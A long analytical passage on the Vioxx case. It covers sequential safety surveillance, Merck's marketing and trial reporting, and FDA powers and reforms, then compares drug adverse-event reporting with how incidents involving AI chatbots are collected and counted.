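The score is zero when *c* is no higher than *μ*. If the drug raises the risk by half, and users have had 30 heart attacks when 20 were expected, the score is 2.2. A single test for a raised risk would need a score of only about 1.35, so an analyst who checked once would report a signal. For repeated checks, the boundary is usually between 3 and 4. If it is 3.5, the analyst would report a signal at roughly 48 heart attacks against 32 expected. Guarding against false alarms from repeated checks takes about two and a half times as much data as a single test.

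The boundary protects only against false alarms caused by chance. If a harmless drug appears to raise the risk by 20% because its users are slightly less healthy than the comparison group, its score will pass 3.5 once the expected number of heart attacks reaches about 186. A larger database will raise this false alarm sooner because it will reach that number faster.

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar problem with weekly vaccine checks that American researchers were developing. They tested their system on an older whooping cough vaccine that they expected to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the older vaccine appeared to cause fewer. The number of recorded seizures had been changing a lot over time, most likely because the health plans were getting better at collecting data.

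In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007), Brown and colleagues replayed old records from nine American health plans through maxSPRT. They tested five known harms, including harm from Vioxx, and two drug-event pairs they believed to be harmless. Four of the five harms produced a signal, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began. Counted from May 1999, when Vioxx was launched, that range runs from June 2000 to August 2002.

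Neither of the harmless pairs produced a signal, but two pairs are far too few to measure how often the method gives false alarms. Even if it wrongly flagged three out of four harmless pairs, it would flag neither of two about 6% of the time.

How soon a signal appears also depends on choices that analysts could reasonably make either way. In a follow-up, *Early adverse drug event signal detection within population-based health networks* (2009), the researchers relaxed their definitions of a new user and a new diagnosis. This added 10% to 20% to the data, and signals tended to appear 10 to 16 months earlier. A claim that records would have revealed a harm by a particular month is therefore less precise than it sounds.

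### Heart attacks missing from the records

A search can also fail because the records do not contain the outcome. Of the 8,143 cases in the Kaiser study, 1,508 were sudden deaths, which the researchers found by linking the health plan's records to California death certificates. With hospital records alone, they would have missed nearly a fifth of the cases.

As with unreported side effects, missing cases need not distort the comparison if the records miss the same share of cases among users and non-users. But false diagnoses lower the apparent relative risk of a harmful drug even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of heart attack, and hospitals record 10 true and 10 false heart attacks among non-users. An equal number of users would have 20 true heart attacks and 10 false ones. The apparent relative risk would be 30/20, or 1.5, instead of 2.

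*Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* (LePendu, Iyer et al., 2012) compared two ways of finding heart attacks in the records of Stanford patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The first relied mainly on the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter at discharge. It found 16 heart attacks among 503 patients who had taken Vioxx and 61 among 2,892 who had not, an odds ratio of 1.52 (0.87 to 2.67). The second used software to search doctors' written notes. It found many more apparent cases and gave an odds ratio of 2.06 (1.80 to 2.35). The researchers concluded that the notes revealed a risk that the codes did not.

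The notes are less convincing than that narrow interval suggests. The software found a heart attack in the notes of 339 of the 1,560 patients on Vioxx, or 22%, far more than could plausibly have had one in about five years. Many of the notes probably referred to something else, such as an old heart attack or a relative's. The coded result was not very different, and with only 16 cases among Vioxx users, statistical significance would have been hard to reach. Written notes can still fill gaps in the codes, but someone has to check a sample of them by hand.

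### The FDA's Sentinel system

The FDA launched its Sentinel Initiative in 2008, after Congress ordered the agency to use health records to look for drug risks. The initiative aimed to cover more than 100 million people. Insurers and health systems keep their own patient files, run the same analysis on them, and return summary results to be combined. *Postmarket Sequential Database Surveillance of Medical Products* (Maro, 2013) describes how the system can use sequential tests to check pairs of drugs and outcomes chosen in advance.

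A system that large would soon have had enough data to detect the risk from Vioxx, but confounding could also have produced a false signal. If the system had covered a third of American users, it would have held about 110,000 person-years of Vioxx use by the end of 1999. At the lower background rate in Graham's excess-case estimate, a 50% rise in risk would cross a boundary of 3.5 after about 4,000 person-years. A false rise of 20%, caused by confounding, would also cross it within about 24,000 person-years. Analysts would have had a signal within months of the launch but no quick way to tell whether it was real. Maro adds that a new drug's first users may differ from later ones, so the earliest results may not apply to later users.

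Healy (2025), in *Drug safety*, quotes a 2015 review which found that Sentinel had not yet been the main source for identifying any new drug risk that led to a major step, such as a withdrawal or a boxed warning (the FDA's strongest kind). Healy, a psychiatrist and longstanding critic of drug regulation, argues that large databases have still not helped to resolve safety questions. He also cites Madigan and colleagues, who found that analyses of similar databases could miss well-established side effects.

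The 2015 standard is hard to meet for a system that mostly tests suspicions raised elsewhere, because a reassuring result leads to no action and so does not count. But regulators sometimes act despite a reassuring result. In 2020 the FDA added a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects to the asthma and allergy drug montelukast, although its own Sentinel study had found no increase in risk compared with inhaled steroids. The agency cited continuing reports of suicide and the availability of other allergy treatments.

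Healy would rely more on doctors who interview their patients. That makes sense for some of his examples, such as genital numbness in people taking antidepressants, which he argues no psychiatric disorder can explain. Interviews would not have worked for Vioxx, because they can't show what caused a heart attack. Healy accepts that large databases have a role in studying heart problems that appear long after people take a drug.

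Sequential testing has become routine for vaccines. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, for instance, describes monthly checks with maxSPRT against the background rates of selected illnesses. The method suits vaccines better than painkillers because a vaccination has a known date, and analysts can usually concentrate on the following days or weeks. A patient may take a painkiller on and off for years, and the pain itself may be a sign of poor health.

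### The advantage of hindsight

As in the Australian study of reports, the researchers in all of these replays already knew which drug and which harm to look for, so they could choose a design that suited both. A regulator without that knowledge would have had to search far more possibilities. Suling and Pigeot calculate that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 kinds of event contains 225 million possible pairs. Even if a test gave a false alarm for only one pair in 10,000, searching every pair would produce more than 20,000 false alarms, with the Vioxx signal mixed in among them.

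For Vioxx, though, this objection is strong only for about the first year. In 1999, research on prostacyclin had already given a reason to watch for heart attacks, and VIGOR gave a much stronger one in March 2000. From then on, a regulator could have put Vioxx and heart attacks at the top of a short list. The signals that Patadia and colleagues and the Utrecht team reconstructed all came after VIGOR, so searching records would not have given the first warning, but it could have tested the trial's warning.

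Some researchers searched medical records for Vioxx's risks while the drug was still on sale. A 2002 study of Tennessee's Medicaid records linked doses above 25 mg a day to a higher risk of serious heart disease. A 2004 American study found more heart attacks among older people taking high doses of Vioxx than among those taking Celebrex. A 2003 study had found no increase compared with other NSAIDs, but it did not examine high doses separately. Merck responded to the unfavourable results by saying that only randomised trials could settle the question.

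Merck was right that confounding could affect such studies, but researchers could use them to compare Vioxx with Celebrex or with no NSAID, and to check whether naproxen protected the heart at all, which VIGOR had not done. The Kaiser researchers did both, using data on heart attacks that had all happened by the end of 2001. The FDA did not post their first results until November 2004, a month after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

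## Merck's incentives and the FDA's limited powers

By the end of 2001, the evidence against Vioxx was strong enough to justify a trial designed to measure heart attacks, but nobody ran one. Merck had little to gain from the result, and the FDA had no power to require the trial.

### What a heart trial would have cost

Merck sold $2.5 billion of Vioxx in 2003, or about $48 million a week. Under the earlier assumptions, a trial able to detect a 50% rise in heart attacks needed about 20,000 person-years. If we assume each person-year cost $10,000, the trial would have cost $200 million, or about a month's sales. Merck spent more than that advertising the drug to the public. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman whose committee had obtained more than 20,000 pages of Merck's documents, put the campaign at $300 million in *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (2005).

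The result of a Vioxx safety trial could have cost Merck much more than running the trial. Merck would have lost most of the drug's $2.5 billion in annual sales if the trial had shown harm, and would mainly have kept those sales if it hadn't. Announcing the trial could also have worried doctors, many of whom could have prescribed Celebrex instead.

The incentive could matter even if nobody at Merck made this calculation. VIGOR's results had two possible explanations, and Merck's staff had strong reason to find the one that protected the company's sales convincing. Merck did draw up a protocol for a heart study in 2002, but then planned to pool the heart data from trials of new uses for the drug, which could also win it new customers.

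### What Merck knew before approval

In 1996 a Merck memo described a problem in designing trials of Vioxx. Many older people take low-dose aspirin to prevent heart attacks. If a trial excluded them, patients on Vioxx might have more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller, because the older drugs share some of aspirin's effect on platelets. If the trial allowed aspirin, the aspirin would irritate patients' stomachs and Vioxx might lose its main advantage. Gurkirpal Singh described the memo to the Senate Finance Committee, along with emails from February 1997, and accused Merck of looking for trial designs that would hide the heart risk.

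The memo is weaker evidence than it sounds. The concern in it was that Vioxx would lack a benefit of older drugs, and Bruce Psaty testified that Merck at first expected this to increase the risk by about 33%. Singh acknowledged that in 1996 the company did not know Vioxx might cause heart attacks directly. Later evidence is more worrying. In testimony quoted in PBS's *Congress Questions Vioxx, FDA*, Psaty said that by April 1998 Merck's scientists knew the drug also disabled one of the body's defences against clots.

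Psaty argued that Merck should have studied the heart as carefully as the stomach. Instead, its early trials were small and short and excluded high-risk patients. Senator John Breaux objected that companies would never get a drug approved if they had to test it for every possible harm. Singh replied that researchers had a specific biological reason to expect this one. Singh's reply is a good answer because that standard would require extra trials only where there was already a reason for concern.

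Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, denied that the company had designed its trials to play down the risk. He told senators that his wife had taken Vioxx until the day of the withdrawal. This is good evidence that he believed the drug was safe, but not that Merck had tested its safety well enough.

### How Merck sold Vioxx after VIGOR

Merck had more than 3,000 sales representatives visiting American doctors about Vioxx. In April 2000, a month after the VIGOR results came out, it gave the representatives a folding pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card. According to the card, patients on Vioxx were 8 times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on other anti-inflammatory drugs, and 11 times less likely to die of any cause.

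The card left out VIGOR and used pooled data from trials before approval. Fewer than 300 patients in those trials had taken 50 mg a day for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 assigned to that dose in VIGOR. The card also listed 3,595 person-years of data behind its death rates. Merck's source was a conference abstract about 3,595 patients treated for an average of five and a half months, or about 1,650 person-years. An FDA medical reviewer told Waxman's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such comparisons.

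On 8 February 2001 the FDA's advisers concluded that doctors should know about VIGOR's heart results. The next day Merck told its representatives not to bring up the trial or the meeting. If a doctor asked, representatives were to say they could not discuss the study because it was not on the label, and then refer to the card. Waxman noted that FDA rules did allow representatives to discuss safety concerns that were not on the label. By late April, Vioxx had 51.2% of American coxib sales, its highest share so far, and Merck was offering bonuses for further growth.

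In May 2001, after *The New York Times* wrote about the heart risk, Merck issued a press release titled "Merck Confirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx". The FDA responded on 17 September with a warning letter that called this claim "simply incomprehensible" given the VIGOR results. The letter also criticised talks given in 2000 by a Merck consultant. Merck replied that the talks had broken company policy. It stopped using the speaker and wrote to the doctors who had attended.

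Waxman's committee received no comparable documents from Pfizer, which sold Celebrex, or from other companies, so his memo could not show whether Merck was worse than its competitors. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter written on Merck's behalf, Heinley (2006) insisted that the company's marketing had been balanced and accurate. That claim is hard to reconcile with the card or with the FDA's letter.

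Doctors who relied on journals could not always tell who had written the articles. Jeffrey Lisse was the first author of a 2003 paper on ADVANTAGE, a three-month trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen. He later said that Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft and sent it to him to edit. McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, treats this as ghostwriting and reports that the paper left out some of the deaths. Lisse said he had relied on the heart data Merck gave him. The VIGOR article, which omitted three heart attacks, also had Merck employees among its authors.

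In 2008 Joseph Ross and colleagues accused Merck of a wider practice of recruiting academics as authors after its own staff or hired writers had done most of the work. Steven Ferris of New York University, whose paper they used as an example, said he had played a substantial part in preparing it, according to American Medical News' *Studies suggest drugmaker skewed clinical trial reports* (2008). Merck said the outside authors had been closely involved. Ferris's denial weakens that example but not Lisse's account of his own paper.

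Merck also pressured doctors who criticised the drug. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that the company approached some critics' deans and heads of department, often hinting that their institutions could lose funding. Merck's later inquiry listed tactics its sales staff had proposed for winning over doctors they considered hostile to Vioxx, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Merck Did Nothing Wrong, Martin Report Says*.

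### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

The Alzheimer's trials raise the most serious questions about Merck's conduct. Merck compared 25 mg of Vioxx a day with a placebo to see whether the drug could prevent or slow the disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from the lawsuits to compare Merck's internal analysis of two of these trials with what the company told the FDA and doctors. Each treatment group had about 1,070 patients.

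| Count | Deaths on Vioxx | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 34 | 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 29 | 17 |
| Psaty and Kronmal's count, complete data | 57 | 29 |

The two counts from 2001 both total 46 deaths, but one is much stronger evidence than the other that Vioxx had an effect. If Vioxx had no effect, chance would produce a split as uneven as 34 to 12 about one time in 600, and one as uneven as 29 to 17 about one time in ten.

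The counts differ because Merck counted deaths over different periods. Its internal analysis was by intention to treat, as the trials' plan required, meaning that it kept patients in their randomly assigned groups and included deaths among those who had stopped taking their tablets. In its report to the FDA, Merck made two choices that narrowed the gap between Vioxx and placebo. It stopped counting deaths in the larger trial 14 days after treatment ended, which removed six deaths from the Vioxx group and none from the placebo group. In the smaller trial, it counted deaths for three months after treatment ended, which added five on placebo and one on Vioxx.

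Merck told the FDA that the deaths did not point to a specific risk. On 5 December 2001 the agency wrote to ask whether the people overseeing the larger trial, which was still running, knew about the excess deaths in the smaller one. Merck replied that the larger trial had no safety monitoring board. It had not told the hospitals' ethics committees either, because it did not believe there was a safety problem and thought the differences were probably due to chance. Yet slides prepared for an internal meeting in November showed that the risk of death across all three of its Alzheimer's trials was 2.4 times as high on Vioxx, even counting only deaths during treatment (p = 0.015).

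The larger trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Psaty and Kronmal believe a monitoring board would have stopped it early. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. The journal articles on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, mentioned deaths but included no statistical test of the difference between the groups, and they described Vioxx as well tolerated.

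These deaths alone could not prove that Vioxx damaged the heart. Most of them had other causes, and in APPROVe the same number of patients died in each group. But heart disease accounted for 15 of the 28 extra deaths on Vioxx in the complete data. Merck knew about a large excess of deaths over placebo while it negotiated the label and defended the naproxen hypothesis, and outside experts should have been able to examine that excess.

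Kronmal had done paid work for a lawyer suing Merck. Peter Kim of Merck pointed to such payments and said the FDA had received complete mortality data. The FDA did receive the data, but more than a year after it had agreed to the new label.

### Merck's defence

After the withdrawal, six outside members of Merck's board hired John Martin, a former federal judge, to investigate the company's conduct. Merck released his report, which ran to more than 1,700 pages with appendices, in September 2006 after a 20-month inquiry. Martin concluded that senior managers had acted with integrity and found no basis for the claim that they had knowingly endangered patients to protect profits. But he criticised "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the risk, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*.

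Merck paid for the report, and a lawyer not involved in the Vioxx cases told the Los Angeles Times that its conclusion could not surprise anyone (*Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*). According to Claims Journal (2006), nobody had directly asked the investigators about conflicts of interest, although one of them said professional ethics would have required them to raise any. William Bowen, who chaired the board's committee, replied that Martin had produced unfavourable findings in an earlier corporate investigation they had worked on together.

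Martin may have been right that the managers were honest, but people can sincerely believe a drug is safe while their company avoids the trial most likely to show otherwise.

Other evidence favours Merck. It sent VIGOR to the FDA in June 2000, and the agency also left the drug on sale. Merck's pooled analysis of 2001 found no significant excess of heart problems over placebo. When APPROVe did find an excess, Merck withdrew a drug worth $2.5 billion a year without being ordered to. Kweder, speaking for the FDA, told the senators that Merck had acted responsibly throughout.

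These points count against the idea that Merck knew in 2000 that its drug was killing people and hid it, but they do not excuse the sales campaign. Even if Merck believed the naproxen hypothesis, it could have told doctors that the hypothesis was unproven.

### What the FDA could and could not do

Before a drug goes on sale, the FDA can insist on particular wording for the label because it can refuse approval. In 2001, it had little of that leverage left after approving a drug. It could threaten legal proceedings to withdraw the drug or ask the health secretary to declare it an "imminent hazard", but otherwise it had to negotiate. In March 2005, Kweder told another Senate committee that the FDA had no authority to tell a company "This is how your label has to look", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*.

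The negotiations over Vioxx lasted from February 2001 to April 2002. Merck rejected several of the FDA's proposals, and the FDA rejected many of Merck's. Kweder said such changes normally took several months at most, but added that both sides had been waiting for more data from ongoing trials.

The new label advised against long-term use of 50 mg and gave VIGOR's heart results, but described their significance as "unknown". It put them under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". Kweder defended the placement, saying the distinction was unhelpful and the FDA was about to merge the two sections. In 2005, Kweder admitted that the agency had failed to put the risk at the front of doctors' minds. Graham testified that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

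The FDA might have got more from the negotiations by withholding approval to sell Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis, which Merck also wanted, until the company agreed to a heart trial. Instead, the FDA granted the approval along with the new label. The label also cited heart data from an Alzheimer's trial as reassurance, four months after the FDA had questioned Merck about the deaths in its Alzheimer's trials.

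FDA officials disagreed about whether the agency needed more power. Kweder asked for stronger authority over labels. Two days later another senior official, Janet Woodcock, told the same committee that the FDA needed no new authority, according to California Healthline's *Top FDA Official Testifies That Agency Requires No New Authority*. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that many critics thought the agency needed more tools and was not fully using the ones it had. Both criticisms seem fair in the case of Vioxx.

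The FDA also took credit for work it had not ordered. *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D.* (2004), its written answer to the senators, credited the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials" for the results that led to the withdrawal. But Merck had started APPROVe before the VIGOR results came out, to find a new use for Vioxx. The statement also claimed that every trial of long-term use had a safety monitoring committee, although Merck had told the FDA in writing that the larger Alzheimer's trial had none.

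### David Graham's testimony

Graham told the Senate in November 2004 that the FDA had "let the American people down" and could not protect them from another Vioxx. He blamed the agency's structure. The Office of New Drugs approved medicines and also decided what to do if they later proved dangerous, so to act against a drug, its staff had to admit that their approval might have been a mistake. Graham's Office of Drug Safety could only try to persuade them to act.

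Graham said that in August 2004, when the Kaiser study was ready for a conference in France, managers pressed him to change its draft conclusion that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. He said they also threatened to stop him presenting the study. According to Graham, a manager called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September. Merck withdrew the drug eight days later.

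The FDA said its scientists had raised ordinary questions about the study's design and statistics, and had pointed out that the label already advised against taking the high dose for more than five days. The agency said Graham had changed his conclusions voluntarily, and he did present the study. Kweder told the senators that disagreement was a normal part of science and that the two offices worked closely together.

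In both accounts, Graham's superiors objected to his conclusion and he softened it. The accounts differ mainly on how much pressure he was under. Other reports make the FDA's version harder to accept in full. According to California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, managers made anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit Graham. But the study's results did change during this period. Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reported that Graham's team corrected how it had selected cases and controls. These changes made a careful review reasonable, even if the pressure on Graham was unjustified.

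The dispute began only about seven weeks before the withdrawal, too late to explain much of the delay. The FDA's organisation may have mattered more in earlier years. When Senator Max Baucus asked whether an independent safety office would be a good idea, Kweder had no objection and said it was worth looking at carefully.

### Where the five years went

The dates divide the time between approval and withdrawal into four parts. The table assumes that the harm began as soon as Vioxx went on sale.

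| Part of the delay | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to first evidence | 20 May 1999: approval | 27 March 2000: Merck announces the VIGOR results | 10 months |
| Evidence to recognition | 27 March 2000 | 8 February 2001: advisers say doctors should be told | 10 months |
| Recognition to warning | 8 February 2001 | 11 April 2002: new label | 14 months |
| Warning to withdrawal | 11 April 2002 | 30 September 2004: Merck withdraws Vioxx | 30 months |

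The longest part, nearly half of the total, came after the warning. The detection lag, from the first harm to its recognition, was about 21 months, and the delay before effective action was more than twice as long.

This division depends on what counts as recognition. In February 2001 the advisers recognised that patients in VIGOR had more heart attacks on 50 mg of Vioxx than on naproxen, but they had not established that the usual dose caused heart attacks. Kweder said the FDA learned this only from APPROVe. If recognition requires that finding, it took four and a half years from the first evidence, and Merck withdrew the drug almost immediately afterwards.

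Under either definition, most of the delay came after the first warning from a trial. Faster detection could have saved at most the first ten months, when relatively few people were taking Vioxx. A heart trial started in 2000 or 2001 could have made much more difference.

### The 2007 law

Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The agency can now order a company to run a study or trial when new safety information raises a serious concern about a drug on sale. It must first decide that reports and searches of medical records would not be enough. It can also order a label change. A company normally has 30 days to propose new wording or object, and discussions then last up to 30 days unless the FDA extends them. The agency can then order the change and fine companies that refuse. A label change should take about three months under this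 process, compared with 14 months for Vioxx.

Ordering a trial could have saved more time, but only if patients joined it quickly. Suppose the FDA had ordered a placebo-controlled trial in February 2001, and Merck had begun six months later and enrolled 10,000 patients over the following year. This is slower than VIGOR, which enrolled about 8,000 in roughly six months. If Vioxx doubled the risk, the trial would have had the 65 events needed to detect this by about September 2002. Repeated checks of the data would have required a stricter test, so the result might have come around the end of 2002, nearly two years before APPROVe's. Slow enrolment would have removed most of that advantage.

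The law also requires companies to register most drug trials and publish their results in a public database. This would have made it harder to leave the Alzheimer's trials unpublished for years, but it would not necessarily have revealed the excess deaths. When Merck reported deaths to the FDA in 2001, it made the difference look smaller by choosing when to stop counting. To notice such a choice, outsiders need data on individual patients, or at least a clear account of the follow-up.

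The FDA used its new powers to require 385 studies and 65 label changes between 2008 and 2012, according to Insurance Journal's *Regulators Urged to Monitor Safety Throughout Drug's Lifecycle*. These numbers do not show how many patients benefited. The FDA can speed up a label change by ordering it, but it can't make doctors read the label, and the 2002 Vioxx label apparently did little to change how they prescribed the high dose.

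### What Merck paid

Merck at first fought each lawsuit separately and won most of the cases that reached a jury. Its lawyers could argue, as defendants can with any diffuse harm, that a particular heart attack might have happened without Vioxx. Some juries ruled against Merck. One ordered the company to pay $4.5 million to a heart attack survivor and his wife, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Former Merck CEO Denies Hiding Vioxx Safety Data*.

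In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims, without admitting fault. Claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke and had been taking Vioxx shortly before it, but not that the drug had caused it. Dividing the settlement by Graham's estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases gives about $35,000 to $55,000 per case. The comparison is rough because the settlement also covered strokes, and many recipients would have fallen ill without the drug.

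In 2011, Merck agreed to pay a further $950 million to resolve a federal investigation. About a third was a criminal fine for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The rest settled civil claims, including claims that Merck had made misleading statements about the drug's heart safety. Merck pleaded guilty only to the unapproved promotion.

Together the two payments came to $5.8 billion, or about 28 months of sales at the 2003 rate. At that rate, Merck would have sold about $6.2 billion of Vioxx between the label change and the withdrawal. Sales are not profit, and Merck also had legal costs and a damaged reputation, so the delay may well have lost it money in the end. But the sales came immediately, while the payments came years later and were uncertain until then. Such a penalty gives a company little incentive to start an expensive trial.

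### The cost of acting too soon

If Vioxx had been harmless to the heart, withdrawing it in 2001 would have hurt some patients. In VIGOR, patients on Vioxx had about 8 fewer serious stomach complications per 1,000 person-years than patients on naproxen. Americans used Vioxx for an average of about 1.4 million person-years annually. If they had all switched to high-dose naproxen and had the same stomach risk as VIGOR's patients, there would have been about 10,000 more serious complications a year. The real number would probably have been much lower, because many Vioxx users had a low risk of ulcers and doctors could have prescribed a drug to protect the stomach.

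On 20 December 2004, less than three months after Vioxx was withdrawn, the US National Institutes of Health announced that researchers had suspended ADAPT, a trial testing whether naproxen or celecoxib could prevent Alzheimer's disease. About 2,500 older people were taking one of the drugs or a placebo. Early figures suggested that heart attacks and strokes were about 50% more common on naproxen than on placebo, with no clear increase on celecoxib. The FDA told people taking naproxen without a prescription to keep to the recommended dose and not to use it for more than ten days unless a doctor advised it.

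The alarm about naproxen was probably false. In 2013 an international group pooled hundreds of trials of anti-inflammatory drugs. Coxibs and high doses of diclofenac, an older painkiller, each raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or death from either by about a third. High-dose naproxen had a relative risk of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.27). If the FDA had taken naproxen off the market in December 2004, many patients would have switched to drugs that were more dangerous for the heart.

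Celecoxib was a harder case. High doses had raised the risk of heart attack and stroke in the trial that the National Cancer Institute halted the same week, which was good evidence of harm. The FDA kept the drug on sale, gave it a boxed warning and asked for a large safety trial. That trial, PRECISION, was published in 2016 and followed about 24,000 arthritis patients who already had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Over the whole trial, 2.3% of the patients assigned to celecoxib had a heart attack or stroke or died of a cardiovascular cause, compared with 2.5% on naproxen and 2.7% on ibuprofen. Celecoxib also caused fewer serious stomach problems than either.

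PRECISION gives good reason to think that withdrawing celecoxib in 2004 would have deprived patients of a useful drug without making them much safer. It does not show that celecoxib is harmless, because it had no placebo group, most patients took a moderate dose of about 200 mg a day, and more than two-thirds stopped taking their assigned drug before the end, which tends to hide differences between the drugs. The trial also took nearly eight years to enrol its patients, so ordering a trial does not guarantee a quick answer.

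A warning is much easier to reverse than a withdrawal. If the FDA had obtained a prominent warning about Vioxx in 2001 and the signal had turned out to be false, some patients would have taken a less convenient painkiller for a few years, and Merck would have lost some sales.

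## Collecting reports of harm from AI users

Spontaneous reporting is the easiest drug safety method to copy for AI, because it requires no trial and no access to medical records. Several organisations have started collecting reports. Editors at the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, write up cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news. The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, gathers stories from people who became delusional after long conversations with chatbots. Doctors publish case reports about their patients, and users complain directly to AI companies.

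To compare products as drug regulators do, an analyst needs many reports about one product, each describing what happened to one person. None of the public collections provides this.

| Collection | Who supplies the reports | What a record contains | Can outsiders add up reports for one system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors and members of the public, mostly from news stories and legal documents | A description of an event, and the system if known | Only roughly, because an entry may cover one victim or thousands |
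| OECD monitor | News outlets | A summary, the type and severity of harm, and the country | No, because an entry may combine several people and products |
| Human Line Project | People who were affected | Personal stories and chat logs | Only for a small, self-selected group |
| Case reports | Doctors | A patient's detailed history | No, because there are too few |
| Company feedback | Users | A complaint about an answer or a conversation | No, because companies keep it private |

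### Incidents in the news

The AI Incident Database is small for a technology with hundreds of millions of users. It had just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) described the difficulties of running it. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 additions between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618. The editors rely mainly on public information, so they often cannot find out which model was involved, and they file some incidents under "unknown generative AI tools".

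Relying on the news also favours harms that make good stories. According to TechRound, the website Cybernews found that 179 of the 346 incidents the database logged in 2025 involved deepfakes. Journalists are more likely to cover a fake video of a politician than a lonely user who slowly stops seeing friends.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues note that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people. The database's editors have proposed grouping such cases as "variants" of a known incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists this as an unsolved problem. Drug databases largely avoid the problem by counting patients, so two people who had heart attacks on Vioxx count as two reports.

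The OECD monitor has the same problem on a larger scale. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models search about 1,000 AI news events a day for incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story may be counted several times.

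By September 2026 the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, but nobody can convert that total into a number of people harmed, because one entry can cover many people and entries may overlap. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* (2025) is a single entry covering at least 12 hospitalisations and one death. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry from four months later, covers dozens of cases and more than one company's chatbot, and may include some of the same patients.

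The totals also depend heavily on how each organisation collects its cases. The OECD's total is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, although both rely mainly on the news. Chung et al. (2026) studied media reports of mental health harm from chatbots and concluded that formal safety monitoring would be needed to find out whether those reports reflect real clinical risks.

### Support groups, doctors and complaint buttons

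The Human Line Project's records are closer to the reports that patients send to drug regulators. By March 2026 the project had stories from 22 countries, including accounts of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a Guardian article quoted by Stephen. Some people also hand over their chat logs, which give researchers a record of exactly what the product did and when. No report on Vioxx contained such a record.

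Researchers relied partly on the project to study nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, or about 20,000 each. They found evidence that the user and the chatbot both contributed to the delusion, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*. But all 19 had suffered harm, so learning which chatbot behaviours raise the risk would also require logs from similar heavy users who stayed well.

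Doctors can add a diagnosis and check for other causes, such as drug use or an earlier illness. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, an April 2026 blog post, argues that published case reports are probably more accurate than the public websites. It adds that most people have never heard of the Human Line Project or the AI Incident Database, so they will not report to either.

AI companies are in the best position to collect reports, because they can put a report button beside every answer and know which model produced it. They also need these reports, because automated monitoring misses many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. Those incidents were faults in running the services, and software should detect such faults more easily than a user's growing dependence.

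Companies have a legal reason not to share what they collect. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. He says many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, without describing them as harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability.

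That might well make products safer, but it could also keep evidence from everyone outside the company. Psaty and Kronmal reconstructed the deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials from documents that lawsuits had forced Merck to release. If AI companies arrange their records to be of little use in court, outside researchers may not be able to investigate harms this way.

### Proposals for a reporting system

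Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose building each reporting system around one product. Their proposal, first published in 2025, has three parts:

1. **Individual reports.** Anyone affected by the product can describe a specific experience with it.
2. **Aggregation.** The organisation running the system combines the reports over time and looks for patterns.
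3. **Action.** Certain patterns lead the organisation to do something, such as investigate further or withdraw an update.

One of their examples is a hospital that collects clinicians' reports about an AI tool for writing up appointments. If the reports showed that the tool often made mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and tell the manufacturer. In another example, a charity collects reports from a bank's loan applicants. The charity uses a sequential test, like those used to monitor drug safety, to check whether an algorithm is treating one group unfairly.

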